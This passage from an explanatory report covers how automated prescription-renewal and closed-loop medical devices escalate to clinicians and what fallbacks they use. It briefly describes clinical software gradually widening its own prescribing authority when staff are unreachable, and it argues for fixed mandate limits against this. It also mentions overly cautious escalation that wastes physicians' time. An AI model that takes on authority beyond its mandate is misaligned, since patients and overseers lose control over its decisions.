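Raising that number reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real failure. Suppose that 2 per cent of messages are lost for harmless reasons. A phone sends 72 messages in a 12-hour shift, so a server that raised the alarm after one missed message would raise a false alarm on about three nights in four. If it waited for three in a row, false alarms would occur less than once in a thousand nights if the losses were independent, but a flat battery could go unnoticed for half an hour. A phone in a basement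 tends to lose several messages together, so the service should set the number from its own records.

The signal shows that the phone works, but not that the physician can answer it, since she may be asleep or in the shower. The service can make a loud test call at the start of her shift, which she must answer, and then rely on silent signals from the phone. If she misses the test call, the service can start looking for a replacement before any patient is waiting. This is better than asking her to press a button every hour, which would keep her awake all night and make her worse at handling a real case.

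The server can fail too, and once it has crashed it can't send an alert. The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, a guide to AI in healthcare, asks teams to consider whether the AI or another part of the care system does the monitoring and alerting. For check-in signals, a separate program on separate hardware is clearly better than self-monitoring. It should monitor both the phone and the server and call a named person when either stops checking in.

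If the duty roster is wrong, a message will go to the wrong person even when the equipment works perfectly. Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Frequency and clinical importance of pages sent to the wrong physician*, found that 14 per cent of the hospital pages they studied went to the wrong doctor, and nearly half of those were urgent or emergency messages. A delivery receipt wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the wrong doctor's pager was working normally.

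The software should look up who currently holds a role, such as "physician on call for renewals", and call that person. This is most likely to fail at shift changes, when each doctor may think the other is covering. To prevent this, the roster can keep the outgoing physician on duty until the incoming one has signed in. This will annoy some physicians at the end of a long shift, but it also gives them a reason to chase a late colleague.

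### How often people respond late

Even nearby hospital staff can take a long time to respond to an alarm. For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), Bonafide and colleagues filmed the care of 100 children for more than 550 hours. The monitors produced 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 called for action. Nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, but only 1.2 minutes when the alarm indicated a lethal heart rhythm. Their response time rose from about 6 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14 in the eighth.

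The nurses were right to ignore most alarms, and they did respond quickly to the worst ones. But their behaviour shows a risk beyond the few minutes of a doctor's time that each overly cautious escalation took in the Doctronic pilot. If needless calls keep coming, the doctor may also start to put off answering, which would delay the necessary calls too.

Some delays start before anyone makes a call. Most hospitals have a rapid-response team, critical-care staff who come to a ward when a patient is getting worse. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* explains that the team depends on ward staff to spot the patient, from vital signs or their own worry, and ask for help. A 2016 Mayo Clinic study by Barwise and colleagues covered 1,725 patients seen by such a team. For more than half, the call came over an hour after the patient first met the criteria for calling. Fifteen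 per cent of the patients with late calls died in hospital, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Sicker or more complicated patients may have had later calls, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

Software can shorten that kind of delay by checking the criteria continuously and alerting a senior colleague whom staff might hesitate to disturb, but it can't make anyone answer. Many pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, for example, now send alerts from the patient's home at any hour, while the heart clinics that receive them usually keep office hours. A clinic open for 40 hours a week is closed for 76 per cent of the time, and an alert that arrives just after it shuts at 5 p.m. on Friday will wait 64 hours until 9 a.m. on Monday.

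Remote monitoring is still much faster than waiting for the next appointment. In CONNECT, a randomised trial of 1,997 American patients (Crossley et al., 2011), it cut the median time from a clinical event to a doctor's decision from 22 days to 4.6. A delay of 4.6 days is good for a slow problem such as a weakening battery, but far too long for an emergency.

The 2023 international consensus statement on running remote device clinics, by Ferrick and colleagues for four heart-rhythm societies, accepts this limit. It treats remote monitoring as a clinic service that patients shouldn't mistake for an emergency line, and it recommends three full-time staff for every 1,000 patients monitored. This is reasonable for devices that deliver urgent treatment themselves, such as defibrillators. It is harder to justify for a prescription service, because a renewal that the software has escalated stays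 undecided until a human replies.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

One way to improve the odds of a reply is to employ people whose main job is to receive the alerts. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, does this in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Its program, Advance Alert Monitor, predicts which ward patients are likely to die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, described how it works and what happened to the patients:

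1. Every hour, a statistical model calculates each patient's risk from laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and other data in the electronic record.
2. If the risk of deterioration over the next 12 hours reaches 8 per cent, the model issues an alert. This happens about once a day for every 35 patients.
3. The alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely. Ward staff don't see it, which spares them the false alarms.
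4. The remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse is on duty at all hours and has no regular patients of her own.
5. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who may start a rescue protocol, arrange an urgent palliative-care consultation, or both.
6. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that the hospital carries out the agreed steps.

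In this system, the hospital nurse is kept free to answer the call, and a colleague elsewhere watches in case she doesn't respond. In most alarm systems, the last two people are busy with something else when the call comes. The 12-hour warning also leaves plenty of time for another call if nobody answers the first.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019, after a pilot at two others. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same risk before the hospital had the program. Within 30 days, 15.8 per cent of the first group and 20.4 per cent of the second had died. After adjustment for illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16 per cent lower with the program (95 per cent confidence interval, 10 to 22 per cent). Patients who never triggered an alert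 did no worse, so the extra attention to others doesn't seem to have harmed them.

The study wasn't randomised. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so they couldn't explain how the program saved lives. They accept that a broader change in hospital culture might account for the result. At its alert threshold, the model picks up only 49 per cent of the patients who deteriorate.

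Other hospitals have sent alerts directly to ward staff, with mixed results. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which nurses largely ignored an automated score, and it changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a more structured attempt at Stanford Hospital, where an alert went to the patient's nurse and physician at the same time and told them to meet and work through a checklist. The rate of emergencies among patients just above the alert threshold was about 10 percentage points lower than expected, though the true effect could have been from 1 to 20 points. Direct alerts can evidently work if they tell two named people what to do next.

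Later evidence on Kaiser's program is thin. A review, *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, summarises a quality-improvement report by Martinez and colleagues that covered all 21 hospitals and 11,723 cases and controls. According to the review, the program supported earlier management of high-risk patients and more uniform work by the rapid-response teams. This shows that Kaiser could run the program at scale, but it doesn't settle whether the program caused the fall in deaths. In March, Kaiser Permanente (2026) still listed the program among its uses of AI.

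A small clinic couldn't afford such a team on its own. Kaiser spreads the cost over 21 hospitals, and several small services could share an answering centre in the same way. These services could also copy the early warning at almost no cost. If the renewal software had contacted the man when he had ten tablets left, the conflict in his records would have been found on a weekday, with several days to resolve it.

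### Calculating an escalation ladder

An *escalation ladder* is the ordered list of people or services to contact, with the time allowed for each to reply. Suppose that a renewal service first calls the physician on duty, who replies in time on 70 per cent of occasions. It then calls her deputy, who replies on 80 per cent, and finally a staffed medical call centre, which replies on 90 per cent. If the three are independent, the chance that nobody replies is

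0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose that all three depend on the same telephone network or paging company, and that an outage blocks every call on 5 per cent of occasions. On the other 95 per cent, the reply rates are as before. The chance that nobody replies becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 = 0.0557, or about 5.6 per cent.

In a service that makes 500 such calls a year, that is the difference between 3 unanswered patients and 28. Adding people does little to help if they use the same network:

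| Arrangement | Calls that nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Three contacts, independent of one another | 0.6% |
| Three contacts, with a shared outage on 5% of occasions | 5.6% |
| The same, with a fourth contact who replies 90% of the time | 5.1% |
| Three contacts, with the call centre on a line the outage doesn't affect | 1.1% |

A separate line for the call centre removes about four-fifths of the failures, while an extra doctor removes less than a tenth. The service should therefore spend first on a second way to reach a contact, such as a landline for someone it otherwise reaches through an app.

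A 5 per cent outage rate would be very bad for a telephone network, but other problems can also prevent everyone on an escalation ladder from answering. A wrong roster may list three people who are all on leave. A major accident may bring every physician in the hospital to the emergency department. If one doctor covers two of the roles on a quiet weekend, the ladder also has one fewer person to contact than it has roles.

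The service has to count the occasions on which nobody on the escalation ladder replied, and find out what they had in common, because measuring each contact separately won't reveal the problem. With the outage included, the three contacts would appear to reply on 66.5, 76 and 85.5 per cent of occasions. Multiplying their failure rates would give an estimate of 1.2 per cent of calls unanswered, about a fifth of the true figure.

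The service should base its time limits on the patient's deadline. The man has a tablet for Sunday morning and needs another by Sunday evening. If his pharmacy closes at 5 p.m. and needs an hour to prepare the drug, a physician must decide by 4 p.m. Three 30-minute limits starting at 11:40 p.m. would end at 1:10 a.m., leaving time to try everyone again after breakfast, when they are more likely to answer. If a patient taking apixaban reports black stools, the service must direct him to emergency care at once, without waiting for anyone on the escalation ladder to answer.

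Calling all three contacts at once would be quicker than calling them in turn, but it would wake three people for one prescription, and each might assume that another was handling it. It is worth doing only when a delay of minutes could harm the patient, and the system should tell the others they are no longer needed as soon as one contact accepts.

Everyone on the escalation ladder must be able to decide the case. A call centre with a 90 per cent reply rate doesn't help if its staff can only take a message. Each person also needs to know what the software found and whom it has already tried. The hospital-discharge policy by Arora and colleagues covers part of this, because its coordinating program passes the full context to the on-call clinician when time runs out. If the last contact fails too, the service must use its fallback.

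### A second AI model as the reviewer

A second AI model would answer within seconds at any hour, which makes it an attractive first contact for escalation, or a last one when no human has answered. There is some good evidence that AI can do part of a reviewer's work. In a Swedish breast-screening trial published by Lång and colleagues in 2023, software assigned each of about 40,000 women's mammograms to one or two radiologists. Compared with the usual two readers, this approach cut the reading work by 44 per cent and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.1.

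Language models can also catch clinicians' mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a model that reviewed their decisions and warned them about possible errors, across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Those with the model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study.

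In both studies, a human still made the decision. The combination works well because people and software tend to fail in different ways. For example, a tired clinician may forget a question that the software always asks. Two AI models are more likely to make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might expect.

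A second model that works from the same information as the first can't catch errors caused by gaps in that information. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed renewals are wrong and the second model catches 80 per cent of errors. If that rate applied to every kind of error, 4 wrong renewals would get through. But if 10 of the 20 are wrong because of something missing from the records, such as ibuprofen that the patient forgot to mention, the second model misses all 10. It catches 8 of the other 10, so 12 wrong renewals get through. A physician might overlook the ibuprofen too, but she can ring the patient and ask, or order a blood test.

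The second model is most useful for catching mistakes the first makes with information available to both. It should work from the original photograph and pharmacy record, because a summary from the first model would carry over any mistakes. Before relying on the second model, the service should plant errors in test cases and count how many both models miss, since the second model's accuracy alone won't show how much it adds.

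The safest role for a second model is to block renewals that the first model would have issued alone. It should never approve a case that the mandate reserves for a clinician. Each objection adds a call to the escalation ladder, so a model that objects too often will worsen the physician shortage. A model that hardly ever objects gives little protection.

For the man with two apixaban doses on record, a second model could confirm that the first had read his bottle correctly, but it couldn't find out why his last doctor halved the dose or take charge of his care. The software should keep calling until a human accepts the case or time runs out.

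## Deciding what to do when no one can be reached

By Sunday afternoon, the software may have called everyone on the escalation ladder several times without a reply. The man took his last apixaban tablet that morning and needs another in the evening. His pharmacy needs a decision by 4 p.m. to prepare the drug before it closes, so the software has to do something by then, even if it only leaves the same message on his screen.

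For a single decision, such as an order, a renewal or a referral, a service has five possible fallbacks. (An insulin pump needs different ones, because it is already treating the patient when the call goes unanswered.)

| Fallback | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and tell the patient where else to go | The mandate rules the action out, or a mistake could do serious harm and waiting does little | A request at midnight for a first antidepressant |
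| Wait and keep calling | The patient is safe until a known time, and somebody will probably answer before then | A renewal for a man with ten tablets left |
| Take a smaller, reversible step | Waiting will do harm, and a limited action would prevent most of it | A few days' supply of a drug the patient already takes |
| Carry out the full action | Waiting will do harm, no smaller step would help, and the mandate already permits the action in these circumstances | An urgent referral for suspected cancer |
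| Summon emergency help | The patient's condition can't safely wait for a reply | Black stools and faintness in a patient on apixaban |

A small step should end on its own. A three-day supply runs out by itself, but someone has to notice a wrong 90-day renewal and cancel it. The software can usually send a whole referral, because an unnecessary appointment does little harm even if nobody cancels it.

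A full renewal is the riskiest fallback because the problem that made the software escalate the case, such as a kidney test missing on Saturday night, is still unresolved on Sunday afternoon.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

The rule for escalation compared the expected harm of a mistake, *p* × *H*, with the cost of a physician's review. When no physician is available, the alternative to acting is a gap in treatment. Let *W*(*t*) be the average harm to a patient who goes without the drug for *t* days. Acting does less harm than waiting when

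*p* × *H* < *W*(*t*).

The invented figures for apixaban in the escalation example were a 2 per cent chance of error and an average harm of $10,000, so the expected harm from acting, *p* × *H*, is $200. Suppose each day without the drug adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stroke, and the service values the harm from a stroke at $500,000. The expected harm from waiting is then $50 a day, so acting is better if the gap will last more than four days.

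In this formula, *t* is the wait still to come, because the software can't undo the harm from doses already missed. A long silence still matters because it suggests that nobody will answer soon.

The harm from a gap in medication rarely grows in proportion to the gap's length. The All Wales Medicines Strategy Group's *Urgent requests for repeat medication* (2025), written for out-of-hours staff in the Welsh health service, lists several factors that affect the harm, including the reason for the treatment, any withdrawal effects, how narrow the margin is between an effective dose and a toxic one, and how fast the body clears the drug.

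According to the same guidance, how long a dose can safely be delayed varies widely. A patient can take a late dose of apixaban until six hours before the next one is due, so someone who takes it at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. can take the evening dose until 2 a.m. For some patients with Parkinson's disease, a delay of 30 minutes could be serious. After a gap of more than 48 hours in taking clozapine, an antipsychotic, the patient must build up to the old dose again. Renewing the old dose might be right on Saturday but dangerous by Tuesday, so a fallback for such a drug needs an expiry time.

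### How poor staffing could widen the software's authority

If a service used this comparison to decide what its software may do, every cut in staffing would give the software more authority. Suppose a patient needs a blood thinner renewed and the physicians reply within a day. Waiting costs $50 and renewing costs $200, so the software waits for a physician. The service then closes its on-call line for a week over a holiday. Waiting now costs $350, so the software issues the renewal itself, even though the patient is no healthier and the software is no more accurate than the week before.

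The service would also save the physicians' wages. Its reports might even improve, because cases that the software decides would no longer appear as unanswered calls. The software could end up prescribing drugs that nobody agreed to let it prescribe, even if no manager intended any of this.

The mandate should therefore limit what the software may do, however long clinicians remain unreachable. The comparison can help to choose among the permitted fallbacks, but it must not add to them. When a call goes unanswered, the software learns nothing new about the patient's condition, such as how well their kidneys are working. An unanswered call may also mean that nobody will check the decision the next morning, or that an outage has left hundreds of patients in the same position, so that one bad rule would harm many of them at once.

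The argument against a fixed refusal is that it can also kill people. Kevin Houdeshell died in Ohio after he couldn't refill his insulin over the New Year holiday. *Pharmacist Allowances for the Dispensing of Emergency or Continuation of Therapy Prescription Refills* (DeRosa, Leung and colleagues, 2021) cites his death as an extreme example of interrupted treatment. A designer who makes the software refuse whenever no clinician can be reached accepts some deaths of this kind, and they may never appear in the software's error rate.

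This is a strong argument against a bare refusal, but it doesn't justify a limit that changes with who is on duty. Pharmacy Times' *Kevin's Law Makes 72-Hour Supply of More Medication Available to Patients* reports that Houdeshell's parents went to their state senator, and that a 2015 law then let Ohio's pharmacists supply up to 30 days of any non-controlled drug in an emergency. The legislature raised the limit in advance for every pharmacy, so no pharmacy could gain authority by being short of staff.

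Some limits on pharmacists loosen when conditions get worse, but someone outside the pharmacy decides when. According to Counsel Stack's *Florida Statutes* (2026), Florida pharmacists may normally give one emergency refill of up to 72 hours' supply, or up to 30 days' supply if the governor declares an emergency in their area. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *2025 Flood Notification* (2025) describes a similar extension after a disaster. DeRosa and colleagues found that pharmacists in Missouri and North Carolina could supply more if the prescriber was incapacitated. A pharmacist can verify that a doctor is too ill to work, but a service can itself cause a call to go unanswered by cutting costs.

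A clinical service could follow the same principle by reporting each unanswered call to the body that granted its mandate. After a set number of unanswered calls, the service would stop taking requests for the affected drug during those hours, and patients would learn this before they relied on the service. In a district with no other night service, stopping could leave people worse off. The body could then add a small emergency step to the mandate, but should do so openly and after looking at the evidence.

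### Emergency refills by pharmacists

American pharmacists already have a small emergency step, the refill that most states let them give when the prescriber is out of reach. The text of Utah's law, in FindLaw's *Emergency refills* (2025), sets out when a pharmacist may use it:

1. The drug isn't a controlled substance, and the patient is currently using it.
2. The prescriber isn't promptly available to authorise a refill.
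3. The pharmacy hasn't already given an emergency refill on the same prescription.
4. The refill is in the interest of the patient's health, and the pharmacist judges that he should have it.
5. She supplies no more than the emergency requires, generally following the prescriber's instructions.
6. She may go beyond three days only if her pharmacy has the prescription on file and it has either run out of refills or expired within the past 30 days. Even then, the limit is 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is less.
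7. She tells the prescriber as soon as practicable.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited this authority to defend the Doctronic pilot, but its memorandum left out the three-day limit on supply and the limit of one refill per prescription. Those two limits keep the pharmacist's power small. Without the second, a pharmacist could dispense three days' supply repeatedly until it amounted to a 90-day renewal that no prescriber had seen.

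An earlier version of the law, in Justia's *Emergency refills* (2012), was stricter and limited every emergency refill to a three-day supply. That is usually enough for a weekend, but too little for a patient who has no doctor for a month.

Other states set very different limits. In the 2021 review by DeRosa and colleagues, the most common limit was 72 hours, but New Hampshire allowed 90 days and Alaska 120. Several states did not specify a number of days. Most states that limited how often a patient could use the rule allowed only one refill, while Indiana allowed one every six months. Such wide variation suggests that the legislatures had no agreed estimate of the risk.

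A cap on days' supply can also be impossible to apply. Pharmacy Times gives the example of an inhaler that holds 30 daily doses. A pharmacist would have to discharge 27 of them to supply only 72 hours' worth. A work group of the NABP, the association of American pharmacy boards, proposed a cap of 30 days or the smallest available pack for such products. Designers should check each drug's packaging before setting its cap, so that the software doesn't offer a supply that pharmacies can't dispense.

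States also differ on how hard the pharmacist must try to reach the prescriber. Under many rules, pharmacists are expected to make a good-faith attempt. California used to require them to make every reasonable effort and to record their basis for going ahead, but it dropped both duties in 2025, according to a California Legislature (2026) bill analysis. The pharmacist must still determine that the prescriber is unavailable and that going without the drug might seriously harm the patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

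Dropping the duty to keep trying may be sensible for a pharmacist with a queue at the counter. But software can easily make and log ten calls, so a service has no good reason to follow California here. The escalation ladder's log would show whether anyone really tried.

### What software can and can't copy

A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges. In *Avoiding Treatment Interruptions*, Abukres, Hoti and Hughes (2016) surveyed 385 Australian pharmacists and found them more willing to supply a drug without a valid prescription to regular customers than to strangers. Software dealing with a patient for the first time should arguably be as careful as a pharmacist with a stranger.

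Pharmacists also often refuse. Pharmacy Magazine's *NUMSAS continues to grow* describes an English scheme in which the health service referred people who needed urgent medicines to pharmacies. Of 245,096 referrals up to February 2019, about a quarter ended without a supply after the patient spoke to a pharmacist. The report doesn't break down the reasons, but a fallback that always supplied three days' tablets would not match what those pharmacists did.

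Community Pharmacy Greater Manchester (2025) warns pharmacists that frequent emergency requests, or requests for drugs that people misuse, may need a closer look. A pharmacy can miss repeated requests if the patient goes to several pharmacies. Software that checks only its own records can miss them too, so it should also check the shared dispensing record for earlier emergency supplies.

In Utah, Doctronic's software couldn't provide the basic emergency supply itself, because its agreement allows only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, and the shortest of these is ten times as long. The better fallback there is to refer the patient to a pharmacist, who has separate legal authority to help. *Kevin's Law*, a page from the diabetes advocacy group T1International, claims that emergency supply rules go underused because patients and pharmacists often don't know about them. A service could partly fix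 that by naming the rule and finding an open pharmacy.

For the man with two apixaban doses on record, the software should do this on Sunday morning while it keeps calling the physician. It can send the pharmacist both records, the time of his last dose and the list of people it has tried to reach. She can ask him which tablets he has been taking and why his doctor changed the dose. If she is satisfied, she can give him enough to last until a physician can confirm the right dose on Monday. If she isn't, he still has most of the day to reach an urgent-care clinic, which he wouldn't have had if the software had waited until 4 p.m.

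### Does emergency supply help patients?

Patients like emergency supply, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm it prevents. In *Summative service and stakeholder evaluation*, Nazar, Nazar and colleagues studied a scheme in north-east England that ran outside surgery hours. Between December 2014 and April 2015, 227 pharmacies dealt with 2,485 patients, most of whom came on Saturdays. The pharmacists supplied 3,226 medicines, about one in seven of them high-risk. Half the patients would otherwise have missed their medicine until they saw their doctor.

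The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Urgent medicine pharmacy service prevents a quarter of patients from going without drugs* (2018) reports that 24 per cent of patients surveyed in a later national pilot said they would otherwise have gone without their medicine, while 41 per cent said they would have contacted an out-of-hours doctor. Only 15 per cent of the scheme's users filled in the questionnaire, and their answers were guesses about what they would have done. The difference between 24 per cent and the earlier 50 per cent may partly reflect which other services were open.

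Both evaluations reported the number of supplies and levels of satisfaction, but not how many strokes or asthma attacks the tablets and inhalers prevented, or how many patients were harmed by a drug they should have stopped. The schemes show that pharmacists can run such a service at scale and that many patients have nowhere else to go at the weekend, but a designer can't use these results to decide whether the cap should be three days or 30.

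A 2015 British study, *Emergency supply of prescription-only medicines to patients by community pharmacists*, found that another weakness was the lack of feedback to the patient's doctor. A doctor could fix the problem with a longer prescription for a patient who runs out every second month, but only if she knows it is happening.

### Two prescriptions that run out on a Friday night

Two patients each take their last tablet on a Friday night, and neither can reach a physician until Monday. One takes amlodipine for high blood pressure, and the other takes apixaban. Neither has symptoms or conflicting records, though the amlodipine patient has no recent blood-pressure reading. The figures below are invented, and the expected harms are in dollars.

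| | Amlodipine | Apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the old prescription is now wrong | 5% | 2% |
| Average harm from 90 days on a wrong prescription | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm from each day without the drug | $2 | $50 |
| **Refusal:** expected harm from three days without the drug | $6 | $150 |
| **Three-day supply:** expected harm | about $2 | about $7 |
| **90-day renewal:** expected harm | $50 | $200 |

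The calculation assumes that the harm from a wrong prescription builds up evenly, so three days of the drug cause one-thirtieth of the harm of 90. It also assumes that if the software renews the drug for 90 days, nobody reviews the case again, and that otherwise a physician decides it on Monday.

For apixaban, the three-day supply is far better than either alternative. Even if half of all the harm from a wrong prescription came in the first three days, the short supply would cost $100, which is still less than refusal.

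The result no longer holds if the dose is seriously in doubt. If the chance of error were 50 per cent, as it might be for the man with two doses on record, supplying three days' tablets would cost about $167 and refusing would cost $150. The software then has no good option on its own, so it needs to find him a pharmacist.

For amlodipine, refusing costs only about $4 more than providing a three-day supply, and an extra trip to the pharmacy could easily cost the patient that much. Amlodipine leaves the body slowly, and it isn't among the Welsh guidance's examples of critical medicines, although that list isn't exhaustive. The software can reasonably tell this patient to wait until Monday and explain which symptoms would need urgent care.

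Many people also take beta-blockers for blood pressure, but DeRosa and colleagues warn that stopping one abruptly can make the heart race or blood pressure rebound, and the Welsh guidance lists these drugs as critical. If each day without a beta-blocker cost $20 and the other figures stayed the same, refusal would cost $60 and a 90-day renewal $50. A designer who compared only those two options would let the software renew for 90 days, even though a three-day supply would cost about $2.

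The apixaban figure of $50 a day is the least certain. The 2024 analysis *Evaluating the effect of inequalities in oral anti-coagulant prescribing on outcomes in people with atrial fibrillation* cites a Dutch study in which people who stopped their anticoagulants had a 58 per cent higher risk of stroke, and a British and Danish study in which their risk was two to three times that of people who continued. These patients often stopped for good, and sometimes because they were already ill, so the studies are weak evidence about the risk of missing one weekend's doses.

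Doctors also interrupt these anticoagulants on purpose, accepting a risk of clots to prevent bleeding during a planned procedure. In a Slovenian registry described in *Risk of Thromboembolic Events in Patients with Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation After Dabigatran or Rivaroxaban Discontinuation*, the typical interruption for such a procedure lasted four days. A patient who misses doses because a physician didn't answer the phone faces a similar risk without that benefit.

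If a physician checked every renewal on Monday and could always reach the patient, a 90-day supply would be nearly as safe as a three-day one. The three-day supply is safer because it doesn't depend on her check. If she forgets, the patient runs out again and complains, whereas with a wrong 90-day renewal he would keep taking the drug.

### Whether it is worse to act wrongly or to do nothing

The comparison assumes that a stroke from a missed tablet is as bad as a stroke from a wrong one, which many people dispute. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. On that view, causing a bleed is worse than leaving a patient without his tablets, so the software should refuse when in doubt.

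James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter morally by itself. Psychologists have found that the preference for doing nothing can lead to more deaths. In a 1990 study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many people said they would refuse to vaccinate a child even if the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes a view similar to Rachels's, arguing that a safety analysis must count the harm that better access prevents as well as the new risks.

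Foot's distinction is a weaker defence for a clinical service than it might seem. A passer-by doesn't owe a stranger a prescription, but a service that invites a patient to rely on it, accepts his request and promises him a physician has taken on a duty to him. It breaks that duty if it leaves him waiting.

Even if Rachels is right, there is still a practical reason to prefer refusal when the two harms are close. A patient who hears a clear "no" knows he has a problem and can look for help, whereas a patient given the wrong tablets thinks it has been solved. This reason does not apply if the software never tells him that it has refused, or if nowhere else is open.

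The law on emergencies settles the extreme cases. Doctors may generally treat an unconscious patient without consent if delay would threaten his life or health and they know of no refusal, but they may do only what can't wait. This exception replaces the patient's consent, not a licence to practise, so a service can't use it to justify prescribing by software. Its limits are still a good model for a fallback. The danger must come from the patient's condition, so a request for cetirizine at midnight isn't an emergency, however long the physician takes to answer. The action must be the least that will deal with the danger, and the ordinary rules must return as soon as somebody can decide.

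## Keeping continuous treatment safe when staff are away

Switching off a pump or ventilator changes the treatment and is often the most dangerous change available, so these devices have no equivalent of refusing a renewal.

When a continuous treatment stops, harm can follow within minutes or take hours. A patient who can't breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if the ventilator stops. Noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure in patients with shock, wears off so fast that the pressure can collapse before a nurse has prepared a new syringe. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so if their insulin pump stops, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours.

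Continuing a treatment can also kill the patient. A pump that keeps delivering insulin while the patient's glucose falls can cause a coma. Stopping a morphine infusion is usually right if the patient's breathing has slowed, because pain is less dangerous than not breathing. A designer therefore has to decide for each treatment what the machine does when its information may be unreliable, and how long that remains safe.

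### How a closed loop works and fails

A closed-loop device has three parts. In an insulin system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm compares the estimate with a target and calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The next readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of such devices, describes how each part can fail.

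Sensors often measure a proxy for the quantity that matters. A ventilator that adjusts oxygen for a newborn relies on a light-based sensor attached to the skin, because nobody can sample the baby's arterial blood continuously. The sensor's reading can differ from the arterial value, especially when oxygen is low. Sensors also drift, lag behind changes in the body and pick up false signals when the patient moves.

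An algorithm that suits the average patient may not suit the one it is treating. An infection can make a patient need much more insulin, and a dose that was right an hour ago can be wrong after a meal or a new drug. Two control loops treating the same patient can also interfere with each other. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so if one loop deepens the anaesthesia, a second may respond by giving more of a drug that raises blood pressure.

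The pump may not deliver the dose the algorithm set. It may be slow to start, have reached its maximum rate or be pushing against a blocked tube.

A loop can also hide a patient's decline while every part works properly. Suppose pneumonia is spreading through a patient's lungs, and the ventilator keeps his blood oxygen at 94 per cent by raising the oxygen in his air supply from 40 to 80 per cent. The monitor shows a steady 94, so no alarm sounds. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would notice how much more he needed. The FDA recommends showing staff how much treatment the device has given, with alarms where necessary. When nobody on the ward is watching the screen, the alarm is essential, and it has to sound when treatment rises as well as when a reading is bad.

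### What the FDA and the international standard ask for

A *fallback mode* is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. The FDA takes this definition from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. The FDA's guidance gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump alerts the user and continues at a fixed, predetermined rate. Engineers call this *open-loop* delivery because no measurement corrects the rate.

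The guidance isn't binding, but its main recommendations make a good checklist:

- The device should start automatic treatment only when it has enough information about the patient.
- It should have limits on the rate, the total amount and the speed of any change. For example, a machine that mixes anaesthetic gases should never supply less than 21 per cent oxygen, the level in ordinary air.
- When it enters a fallback mode, it should tell the user why, what it is now doing and how much treatment the patient has already received.
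- It should warn the user when it nears its limits, for instance if a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.
- It must not get in the way of a user who wants to take over. Before automatic treatment resumes, it should ask what the user gave in the meantime.
- It should log every change of mode and every intervention, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure.

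The FDA refers manufacturers to the IEC standard for measures such as how quickly a loop responds, how far it overshoots its target and how long it takes to settle. Manufacturers should also identify the disturbances the loop will face and show that it stays within its specifications during them. For alarms, the FDA recommends IEC 60601-1-8, which distinguishes silencing an alarm from accepting responsibility for it.

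On an unstaffed ward, the weak point of a fallback mode is its reliance on a user to respond. The guidance tells designers to allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to test whether users can do what a fallback mode requires of them. It sets no minimum time that the fallback must last. A fixed rate that is safe for the ten minutes a nurse takes to arrive may be dangerous after six hours. The designer should therefore state how long each fallback rate is safe and compare that time with the slowest recorded replies for that ward at the same time of night.

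### What insulin systems do when something goes wrong

Automated insulin delivery is the closed-loop treatment that people most often use with no clinician nearby. ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, compared five systems in July 2026. Each delivers a steady background dose, called *basal* insulin, and adjusts it according to the sensor. They behave differently when the sensor signal disappears:

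| System | First response to lost sensor data | What happens if the data don't return |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Gives a basal rate set by the algorithm, without adjusting it for glucose | Switches to preset rates unless the user enters a blood reading in time |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Switches to preset rates after 20 minutes | Stays on them |
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives a basal rate set by the algorithm | Stays on it |
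| twiist | Switches to preset rates within 30 minutes of losing automation data | Stays on them |
| iLet | Asks for blood readings and calculates doses from them and from the user's past needs | After 72 hours, stops delivering insulin until the sensor reconnects |

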